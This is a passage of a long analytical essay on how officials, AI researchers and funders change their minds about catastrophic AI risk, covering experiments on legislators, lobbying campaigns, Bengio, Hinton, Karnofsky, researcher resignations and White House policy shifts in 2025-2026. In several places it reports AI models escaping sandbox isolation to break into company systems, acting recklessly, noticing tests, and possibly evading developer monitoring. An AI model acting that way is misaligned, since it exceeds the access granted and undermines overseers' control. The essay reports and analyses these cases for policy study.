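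Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about what AI would do than about what government should do about it. Many officials in both parties said they knew too little to make decisions about AI. These officials might be easier to influence than people who have spent years on the arguments, but comparing two separate samples can't confirm that.

*What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* describes an earlier survey of 690 local officials in October 2020. The survey focused on adopting particular uses of AI, so it can't serve as an earlier measure of the same opinions.

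*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on state legislators, though it measured only attention. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails contained a story about AI's effects, others contained expert information, and the comparison emails only described the think tank. Engagement was 34% higher with the stories and 28% higher with the expert information than with the comparison emails. These increases are relative, so if 10% of offices had engaged with the comparison emails, 13.4% would have engaged with the stories.

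The introduction to a later summary, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), describes the stories as "just as persuasive" as expert information. "Just as interesting" would be more accurate, because an aide who engages with an email about AI may become more worried, less worried or neither.

AI policy in American states looked bipartisan at first. *How new issues become polarized* examines whether that will last, using a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. If AI splits legislators along party lines, the Danish experiments will become a better guide to how they interpret evidence about it.

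Crisis exercises are another way to reach officials. Examples include exercises run by RAND and Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of AI. Officials can learn from an exercise that nobody knows who has the authority to shut down a dangerous model, which is useful to know at any P(doom). Exercises are less suited to changing P(doom), because the scenario assumes the crisis happens. A player who leaves with a higher estimate may have learned something about how governments fail, or may only find the crisis easier to imagine. To tell whether an exercise changed views, organisers need private estimates from before it and from some months later, both from players and from officials who didn't play.

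### Why a list of supporters doesn't measure persuasion

Advocates who brief legislators report much more dramatic results. ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligence, meets lawmakers individually and asks them to take a public position. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers meetings between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were with MPs, about as many with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that the number of meetings has since doubled. In the report on its first year or so, ControlAI says that it has briefed more than 200 parliamentarians and that more than 110 British lawmakers recognise superintelligence as a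 national security threat. By July 2026, more than 125 lawmakers backed the campaign, according to Fortune (2026).

Some of the 110 supporters signed after emails from constituents, so dividing 110 by the 200 people briefed does not show that the briefings persuaded 55% of those who heard them. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that more than 10,000 such emails produced between five and ten signatures.

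Even an exact success rate would not show how many lawmakers the briefings persuaded. Suppose 200 lawmakers accept a briefing and 110 then sign. If 90 of them would have signed when asked, even without a briefing, then the briefing persuaded 20 of the 200, or 10%. If only 10 would have, it persuaded 100, or 50%. ControlAI's records would be the same in both cases. Lawmakers who are already worried about AI are also more likely to accept the meeting, so the success rate is a poor guide to how those who declined would have responded.

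Other influences can make a briefing's effect hard to identify. The House of Lords Library records that a question in the Lords about keeping AI under control cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight. A lawmaker who heard both the warning and a briefing might credit either one. Lawmakers can also change position without changing their minds. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize* (2025) reports that US state legislators take cues from constituents and national politicians when choosing priorities. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* mentions a bipartisan briefing on AI's dangers that Senator Bernie Sanders planned for September 2026. For the same reasons, it will be hard to tell whether that briefing influenced any votes that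 follow it.

The briefings may still work. The 45-minute Brazilian session changed policy, and the audience at Harvard became more worried in about an hour. A campaign can also succeed without changing any lawmaker's views, by finding those who already agree and getting them to say so in public, and this could matter a great deal for policy.

### What carries over to AI

The habits found in these experiments probably carry over to AI risk, at least in part. If officials underreact to the difference between a small study and one 11 times its size, they are unlikely to treat a 5% estimate based on a large and consistent body of evidence very differently from one that is mostly a guess. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more appropriately to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. An adviser on AI could similarly try reporting how many models a test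 covered and how many failed.

A bias towards good news would matter more for AI than for school enrolment, because evidence about AI keeps arriving and points both ways. Suppose an official who puts the risk at 10% sees three alarming results, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, and three reassuring ones, each with a ratio of 1/5. The official should stay at 10%, because the results cancel out. If the official gives each alarming result a ratio of 3 instead of 5, the estimate falls to 2.3%. An official who has spent years warning about AI could instead underweight the reassuring results and end up with an estimate that is far too high. These numbers are invented, and the Brazilian results give some reason to hope that the actual bias is small.

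The experiments apply less well to catastrophic AI risk where they relied on repeated outcomes. Vivalt and Coville told participants that the new results came from replications, and the presenter in Brazil could cite several trials of tax reminders. Mayors could also watch what happened to their own revenue. Researchers can't run repeated trials of an AI catastrophe, and a government that delays AI won't find out whether it prevented one. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials prefer large studies from places like their own, but evidence about losing control of AI can't come from large studies or from similar places.

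Officials in these experiments also didn't have to choose between experts who disagreed. The presenter in Brazil described a body of research with consistent findings. A minister who asks about AI will hear from one well-qualified person that the risk is 25% and from another that it is 0.1%, and can believe whichever estimate suits existing policy. The Danish councillors misread a table of four numbers, so politics should have far more influence on how officials judge disputed testimony.

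Finally, tax reminders are cheap, mayors can introduce them without much opposition, and no industry stands to lose billions from them. The effect would therefore probably be smaller than 10 points for something like a compulsory six-month delay. The 10-point figure is a better guide to small measures such as incident reporting, which an official can adopt at little cost and drop if they don't help.

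The findings should apply best to the smaller questions that inform estimates of P(doom), such as whether a model helps novices make a weapon. Researchers can repeat a test of that question and officials can learn the result within months, so it resembles a question about school meals much more than the question of extinction does.

### A study that could fill the gap

Adam Zelizer has already run an experiment that briefed legislators and kept a comparison group. While working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators and briefed each of them on four bills chosen at random, according to an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. About 19 legislators would have heard a briefing on any given bill, and the other 56 served as the comparison group for that bill. *How Responsive Are Legislators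 to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018) reports the full experiment.

For AI, researchers could recruit 400 local officials and legislative aides, which looks feasible because Hatz and colleagues got about 500 local officials in each wave. Each person would privately estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 and give the lowest and highest figures they would defend. They would also rank AI against other dangers and give their view of a law that requires safety tests before release. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of four accurate half-hour briefings.

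| Briefing | What it should mainly change |
|---|---|
| Whether models behave differently when they notice a test | The estimate of the risk |
| How long safety tests take and what they cost | Support for the law |
| Whether rivals would gain from a delay | AI's place among other dangers, and support for the law |
| Repairs to water pipes | Nothing about AI |

All participants would answer the same questions, in the same format, after a week and after six months. The researchers would also record what participants did, such as whether they asked for a draft of the law or put it on a committee's agenda. With 100 people in each group, the study would have a good chance of detecting a rise in support from 40% to 60%. It would probably miss a rise of five percentage points, so a null result would rule out only large effects.

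National legislators are too few and too busy for this, but an advocacy group could run a simpler version at almost no cost. If 200 lawmakers agreed to a meeting, the group could brief a random half immediately and the other half three months later. Just before the later meetings, it would invite all 200 to sign the same statement. The difference between the two halves' responses would measure the briefing's effect, and all 200 would still be briefed. Someone independent should collect the private estimates, since lawmakers may not want to disappoint the person who briefed them.

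The four-briefing study could also show which kind of information changes policy. If the briefing on model behaviour raised people's estimates of the risk but not their support for the law, and the briefing on costs affected their support but not their estimates, then someone who wanted the law passed would do better to make the tests quicker than to argue about P(doom).

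## Public changes of mind by researchers and funders

Experiments on officials seldom record why a particular person changed their mind, but several prominent AI researchers and one major funder have explained at length why they changed theirs. In most of these cases, they revised a judgment narrower than P(doom), such as how soon human-level AI would arrive or whether a company deserved trust.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

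Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for work that made modern AI possible. Hinton and Bengio expected human-level AI to take decades or longer until they saw the chatbots of late 2022 and early 2023.

Hinton left Google in spring 2023 so that he could speak openly about the risks of AI, according to Matuschak's *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*. He told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. For most of his career he had assumed that artificial networks were poor imitations of the brain. But GPT-4 had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain and contained far more knowledge than any one person, so he began to suspect that computers had the better way of learning. Copies of a model can also share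 what they learn many orders of magnitude faster than people, who convey about 39 bits a second in speech. Hinton concluded that a machine using only the principles of human intelligence would end up more capable than humans.

Bengio gives his fullest account of changing his mind in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument, but he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and carried on with his work.

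When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its mistakes and found some, but over the next month or two he grew more and more impressed. Then GPT-4 showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, apparently without any new design principle. Bengio had argued in his papers that reasoning would need ingredients that were still missing, so this progress was strong evidence for him because his theory had made it improbable. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

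A shorter timeline doesn't by itself make AI dangerous. Bengio also read more about safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He realised that people could cheaply retrain a harmless model for malicious purposes. He had read the first point in Russell's book years earlier, but it mattered much more once there might be only five years left to solve the problem.

In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI research, as Fortune (2023) reported. In April he wrote that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". Hinton didn't sign it, saying that if Americans stopped, people in China wouldn't. He was objecting to the policy, not to the worry behind it. In May both men headed the list of signatories to a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according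 to the newsletter Obsolete. The statement proposed no particular measure, so they could both sign it while still disagreeing about a pause.

### Bengio's optimism, and why his policy stayed the same

In January 2026 Bengio said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that Bengio had felt "desperate" three years earlier because he had no idea how anyone could solve the problem. He now believed that his non-profit, LawZero, could solve it.

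LawZero has proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and would only make honest predictions about the world. Companies train most leading models to achieve objectives, such as pleasing users, and Bengio thinks this can teach the models to mislead people or resist being switched off. Scientist AI could also serve as a check on more autonomous systems by predicting the results of their actions. Critics doubt that the design would be as safe in practice as in theory, or that it could catch up with the companies' models in time.

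This update is harder for outsiders to assess than the one in 2023. Anyone could try GPT-4, but Bengio attributes his optimism to a line of thinking rather than a single breakthrough. According to Goldman, Bengio admits that few others who focus on catastrophic risk share his optimism.

Bengio's public statements nevertheless became more urgent. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). The next month, he and Hinton joined more than 400 colleagues in asking for models capable of hacking to be cut off from the internet by default (Kervin, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, 2026). In an essay for *Transformer*, *If you prioritize safety, leave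 frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he told safety-minded employees that it was time to leave, though he said he had "never been more confident" that people could build AI that stays under human control.

These positions are consistent if Bengio has revised two estimates in opposite directions. Suppose someone raises the chance that a safe design exists from 20% to 60%, but lowers the chance that companies would adopt it in time from 50% to 10%. The chance that a safe design exists and is adopted in time then falls from 10% to 6%. Bengio hasn't published numbers like these, so this is only one way to read him.

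He also said, in remarks Fortune reported, that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. By that standard, he could become much more optimistic and still have no reason to want less caution.

### How Karnofsky moved Open Philanthropy's money

Holden Karnofsky's change of mind had the most traceable consequences because he ran an organisation that gave money away. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) follows the change through his published writing.

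In 2011 Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He already agreed that AI could be an existential risk, but he knew little about AI research and saw that few of the people who "ought to know better" endorsed the institute's mission or its ability to carry it out.

By 2015 Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, the foundation funded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its staff did what they called a "shallow investigation" of AI risk, mostly through informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already warned about it. Karnofsky also credited an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with changing his mind. He came to think that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody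 had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. Karnofsky wrote that he had misjudged the cause and hoped to recognise the next important one sooner.

Karnofsky mainly changed how he interpreted the experts' silence. If a field has studied a danger and its members aren't worried, their silence is evidence against it. With a likelihood ratio of 1/5, for instance, that silence would lower a 10% estimate to 2.2%. If nobody in the field has studied the danger, the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should return to about 10%. Karnofsky could make that correction without learning anything new about AI. The correction was sensible, but he made it after consulting people who had already warned of the danger, so he was more likely to hear arguments for it than against it.

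Between 2016 and 2023, Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research. MIRI, which Karnofsky had turned down in 2011, received $14 million, and OpenAI, then a non-profit, received $30 million.

The foundation's leader described the change of mind in writing before the foundation gave the money. No other case here connects a judgment to an action so directly. Some of the money might have come anyway, since Elon Musk had given $10 million for research on AI risks at about the same time. The foundation also ranks causes by how neglected and how important they are, so AI safety could have risen partly because few others were funding it. Giving money doesn't necessarily reduce risk, and OpenAI is now one of the companies that Bengio urges safety-minded people to leave.

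### Sceptics who saw the same chatbots

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same chatbots they did but did not become alarmed. Goldman reports that LeCun doesn't think today's systems pose catastrophic risks.

LeCun argues that models trained mostly on text don't learn how the physical world works and can't plan well, so making them bigger won't produce human-level intelligence. He also thinks it is a mistake to assume that an intelligent machine would want power. In his view, humans seek dominance because they evolved as a social species, whereas engineers choose what an AI system pursues. He expects engineers to make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. He has therefore opposed restrictions on AI research and favoured publishing models' weights.

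Later evidence has weakened parts of the first argument. In a podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. About a year later, chatbots could answer questions about such situations. That failed prediction is a reason to expect capable AI sooner than LeCun did, but it has little bearing on his second argument, because a system can understand how objects move without wanting to rule anyone.

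Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject P(doom) estimates as a basis for policy, have a different reason for staying calm about new models. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes what a system can do from how much power people give it. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and banks to be similarly slow to hand important decisions to AI. They think a machine that misread its instructions badly enough to threaten humanity would fail at smaller jobs first, so nobody would trust it with bigger ones. Anyone who accepts this argument will treat an impressive test score as almost no evidence of catastrophic risk (a likelihood ratio near 1). Companies rushing to give AI agents authority over dangerous equipment would be much stronger evidence against the argument.

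The break-ins of summer 2026 are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of the AI company Hugging Face. Security specialists can also read the episode as an ordinary security failure. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, quotes Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who says that recent incidents have "generally been security incidents" and thinks better security practices may be the more attainable place to start. Dinaburg doesn't claim to know what later models will do. The break-ins weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because they show that AI can take access people never meant to give it, but they don't show that people would be unable to take it back.

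### Timelines that moved in both directions

Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027* have revised their timelines more openly than almost anyone else. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) was 2028, and some co-authors expected it later. The year in the title was never the group's median forecast. The group later agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor on several policies.

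In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave his forecast as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The group's revised model, published at the end of the year, also produced later dates, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before it could fully automate coding.

The forecasts then moved back toward earlier dates. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his date for a narrower milestone, the replacement of a company's software engineers, more than a year earlier. The group has since published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* describes. Its title is not a new timeline, although many people mistakenly read the first scenario's title as one.

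A two-year delay does little by itself to reduce the risk, though critics could easily take the 2025 revision as a retreat from the group's warnings. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a 20% estimate falls to about 16% after two extra years, but it may not fall at all if companies spend that time racing.

### Coxon, Hubinger and the choice to stay

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, which he had joined four months earlier after working at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger, who kept his job, put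 the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger also judged the risks from current models to be low. The two judgments are compatible because they concern different systems. For example, someone could give superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years and a 25% chance of killing everyone if it does, which gives a 10% risk even if today's models add none. Hubinger published no such breakdown. A reassuring test of a current model should therefore barely change the estimate, unless the result is also evidence about later models.

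Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that his breaking point was the combination of models becoming harder to monitor and the pressure to win. He did not describe a jump in P(doom). He said models' awareness of being tested had become "just a daily fact" of the work. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. Hall adds that the Hugging Face breach helped persuade him to speak out.

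Other people who left seem to have gone through something similar. New York magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October. A Chinese commentary on the interviews, *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), points out that they knew about the risks before they joined, but their trust in the companies and their leaders changed. An annual survey of their P(doom) could have missed this change.

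A small extension of the delay model shows why Coxon and Hubinger could agree about the danger and still choose differently. Let p be the probability of catastrophe. Suppose an employee's safety work removes a fraction s of that risk, while their help in speeding up the race adds a fraction c. By staying, the employee lowers the risk by

p × (s − c)

Which choice is better depends on whether s is larger than c. A higher p only makes the decision more important. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. Pretraining mostly makes a model more capable, so he would understandably think c was larger in his case. Hubinger's work is meant to increase s.

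Both fractions also depend on what competitors would do. Coxon says people at Anthropic think no rival will act as responsibly as they do, so they had better get there first. He told Axios that this thinking can turn into "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the situation as a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone.

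Bengio's October essay argues that safety researchers should leave the companies too. He grants that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack, but says that safety work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and that it isn't slowing the race enough. If he is right, c may exceed s even for someone like Hubinger. Some evidence supports staying. In September, OpenAI shelved a model that had fallen short in internal alignment tests, which needed staff to run them, according to the Reuters report "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". If the most worried people all left, those who remained might also approve the next release more quickly. Nobody has measured s or c, so Bengio's advice rests on judgment more than his confident tone suggests.

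### How far to trust these accounts

People are bad at remembering what they used to think. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Afterwards, if students thought an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they really had.

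Bengio described his change of mind differently in 2023 and 2026. In August 2023 he wrote that he had first looked for ChatGPT's failures, and that his concern had then grown gradually over the winter and spring. In October 2026 he wrote that when ChatGPT came out "the cognitive dissonance became too much", and that from that moment he felt he had no choice. The later account describes a single moment instead of several months and leaves out GPT-4. The earlier account is probably more accurate because it was written closer to the events. It suggests that prolonged use of improving models moved him more than ChatGPT's launch did.

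Counting famous converts is also a poor way to estimate how many researchers have changed their minds, or in which direction, because some statements get far more attention than others and a researcher who thinks much the same as last year has nothing new to announce. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, though plenty of people had said similar things before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why this warning spread when the others didn't. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the Hugging Face breach and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had already primed the public.

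Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) mentions critics who think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite rules that would protect them. That doesn't explain Coxon's case well, because he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people are often wrong. The better-known figures have interests too. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work of Bengio's LawZero, and LeCun has founded a company to build a kind of AI that he says text models can't become. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He could be doing so again, and in 2023 he acknowledged that biases probably still affected his thinking.

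Colleagues also influence researchers' views. Lambert considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, and thinks that people inside the leading companies, Anthropic above all, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He admits that many of them predicted AI's progress better than he did. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who stayed, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. They may know more about unreleased models, but the same pattern would appear without any secret evidence, because those who believed earliest in very powerful AI also joined earliest and rose furthest.

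### What a dated record would add

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. If the engineer said that, it was a bad forecast. But without a name, a date and the exact words, nobody can score it or check whether the engineer revised it.

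Bengio's forecast from August 2023 is much more useful. It implies a 90% chance that human-level AI arrives between 2028 and 2043. If it arrives outside that range, either his forecast was wrong or the remaining 10% chance occurred. He would still have to define "human-level" for anyone to check this.

Hubinger's estimate is harder to test. Like *Challenger*'s nine safe flights, humanity's survival until September 2036 would be weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 between a forecast of 10% and a forecast of zero. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to check the forecast. Hubinger could make the estimate more informative by adding shorter-term forecasts, such as the chance that a model evades its developer's monitoring for a month before the end of 2027, and by saying how much each outcome would change the 10%.

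Companies could keep such records too. In July 2026 Anthropic described three break-ins by its models as mainly operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Both statements are public and dated, so outsiders can see that the interpretation changed and debate whether one more incident and a closer look at the models' reasoning justified the change.

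The most valuable records would come from people who are not making a public announcement. A few hundred researchers inside and outside the companies could privately report their estimates of catastrophic risk every six months, along with the policies they support and what would make them resign. These records would give people who never changed their minds as much weight as those who did. They might show, for example, that most people who quit had the same risk estimates as colleagues who stayed, but had begun to lose trust in management a year before leaving.

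## The White House's changes of position on AI oversight, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 President Donald Trump abolished his predecessor's rules on AI safety testing. In June 2026 his administration forced two of the world's most capable models offline, then allowed them back online within three weeks. In September Trump blamed calls for restrictions on a "sick conspiracy", and fifteen days later he signed a safety accord with six companies. Orders, letters and public posts date most of these steps, but the motives are harder to establish. No senior official seems to have published an estimate of catastrophic AI risk, and most accounts of the arguments inside the White House come from anonymous sources.

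### Undoing Biden's policy

President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies training the largest models to share certain safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* lists similar remarks by other officials. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to get rules written in its favour. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

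These officials' statements went further than their actions, since the renamed centre still tested models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026).

In a framework for AI legislation published on 20 March 2026, the White House (2026) asked Congress to override state laws that placed undue burdens on the industry, and not to create any new body to regulate AI. But it asked Congress to make sure national security agencies could understand the most advanced models and plan for any dangers. National security was therefore already a partial exception to deregulation before the events of April.

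### What officials learned from Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find weaknesses in software and exploit them with little human help. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the company withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 40 organisations that build or run critical software, so they could repair their systems first.

The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reports that officials in Washington thought Mythos had fundamentally changed the contest between attackers and defenders, because it could string several vulnerabilities together on a scale that people cannot match. An official who believed that fears about AI were exaggerated would not have expected such a model so soon, so Mythos was strong evidence against that belief. It was weaker evidence about the risk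 of extinction. Hacking is one of the abilities a system would need to escape human control, but Mythos's skill at it doesn't show that a later system would try to escape.

The first alarm relied heavily on Anthropic's word. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* reported that few people had seen the model by late April and that even the main US civilian cybersecurity agency had no access. Better evidence came by early May, when the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products and British government tests had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good as Mythos at carrying out a complete cyberattack, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities and guessed that Chinese developers were six to twelve months behind. Amodei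 had a product to promote, but the British result suggests that the ability was real and that other companies would soon have it.

Reports disagree about when senior officials became worried. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), citing unnamed people, says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned bank chiefs about Mythos on 7 April, the day of the announcement. GZERO Media puts the meeting three days later.

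Sources also disagree about when Vance held a call with the heads of the main AI companies. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* puts it about a week before the release. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts it in the same week as a report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos, and so after the release. TheWrap, relying on other outlets, also reports that a White House briefing on the model had made Vance increasingly concerned, and that he told the executives, "We all need to work together on this." If the earlier dates are right, officials knew about Mythos before the public did.

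The administration met Amodei on 17 April. By early May it was opposing Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, partly for security reasons and partly, it said, because Anthropic might not have enough computing power left to serve the government. Anthropic denied this. Unnamed officials told the New York Times that Trump was considering a formal review of new models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let CAISI test their new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

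Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further on television on 6 May, saying that companies should release future models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

### From extinction to hacking

Biden's officials had focused heavily on existential danger, while Trump's officials, as Goldman points out, talked about cyberattacks, infrastructure and rival countries. The facts had changed as well as the framing, but the new framing probably made it easier for Trump's officials to change policy.

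The Treasury already had to worry about attacks on banks, and the NSA about attacks on government networks. Officials could act on those dangers without accepting any theory about a superintelligent machine's goals. Vance and Sacks had ridiculed people who feared that AI would escape control, and restricting a hacking tool didn't require either of them to admit that those people had been right. Platformer's writer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks the administration had come to see that safety concerns were "no mere hand-wringing". Officials had come to see this about hacking, but the evidence doesn't show that they had changed their view of the risk of extinction from AI.

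The frame also changed how the competing risks fitted together. Most officials thought that a general slowdown would help China. Keeping a hacking tool out of foreign hands, however, could protect the American lead, so someone who cared only about China might support it. (In the small model of delay, such a restriction could lower q instead of raising it.)

That argument works only while American models lead China's. Chris McGuire, who served on Biden's National Security Council, told GZERO Media that America's willingness to hold models back depends on China being several months away from matching them. By late June, two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. If the evaluations were right, withholding an American model would keep little from China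 while denying defenders a useful tool.

### The order that Trump cancelled

By mid-May officials had drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but he postponed the signing indefinitely while executives were on their way to the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

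*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) draws on press accounts of that day. Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, phoned Trump to object, although he had reportedly indicated earlier in the week that he would not. Musk and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, also called. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system and that a later president could easily make it compulsory.

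TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) reports that two unnamed senior officials then described three camps to Politico. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, which also relies on unnamed sources, adds that Bessent was worried about the financial system.

| Main figures | Risk they reportedly put first | Policy they wanted |
|---|---|---|
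| David Sacks | Regulation lets China take the lead | Little or no oversight |
| Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Emil Michael | China or other rivals misuse models like Mythos | Tighter restrictions |
| Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles | Attackers use new models against banks and other critical systems | A voluntary first look for the government |

Sacks and Hegseth both cited the danger from China but drew opposite conclusions. Sacks focused on how fast American companies could move, while Hegseth focused on who might get hold of what they built. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was trying to satisfy both industry and the security agencies. This account may flatter Bessent and Wiles, because one of Politico's two sources still hoped to persuade Trump to sign the order they favoured.

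Trump signed a version of the AI executive order on 2 June. Bessent helped get it through, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that the main change was to cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* makes the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models are advanced enough to be covered. Companies may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Another clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

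The order's focus on hacking also limited its scope. The NSA's threshold depends on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to deceive its developers, would fall outside the scheme unless it was also good at hacking. Although the order creates a testing scheme, its introduction still praises Trump for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had imposed, the language officials had used when they abolished an earlier testing scheme.

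### Twenty days in June

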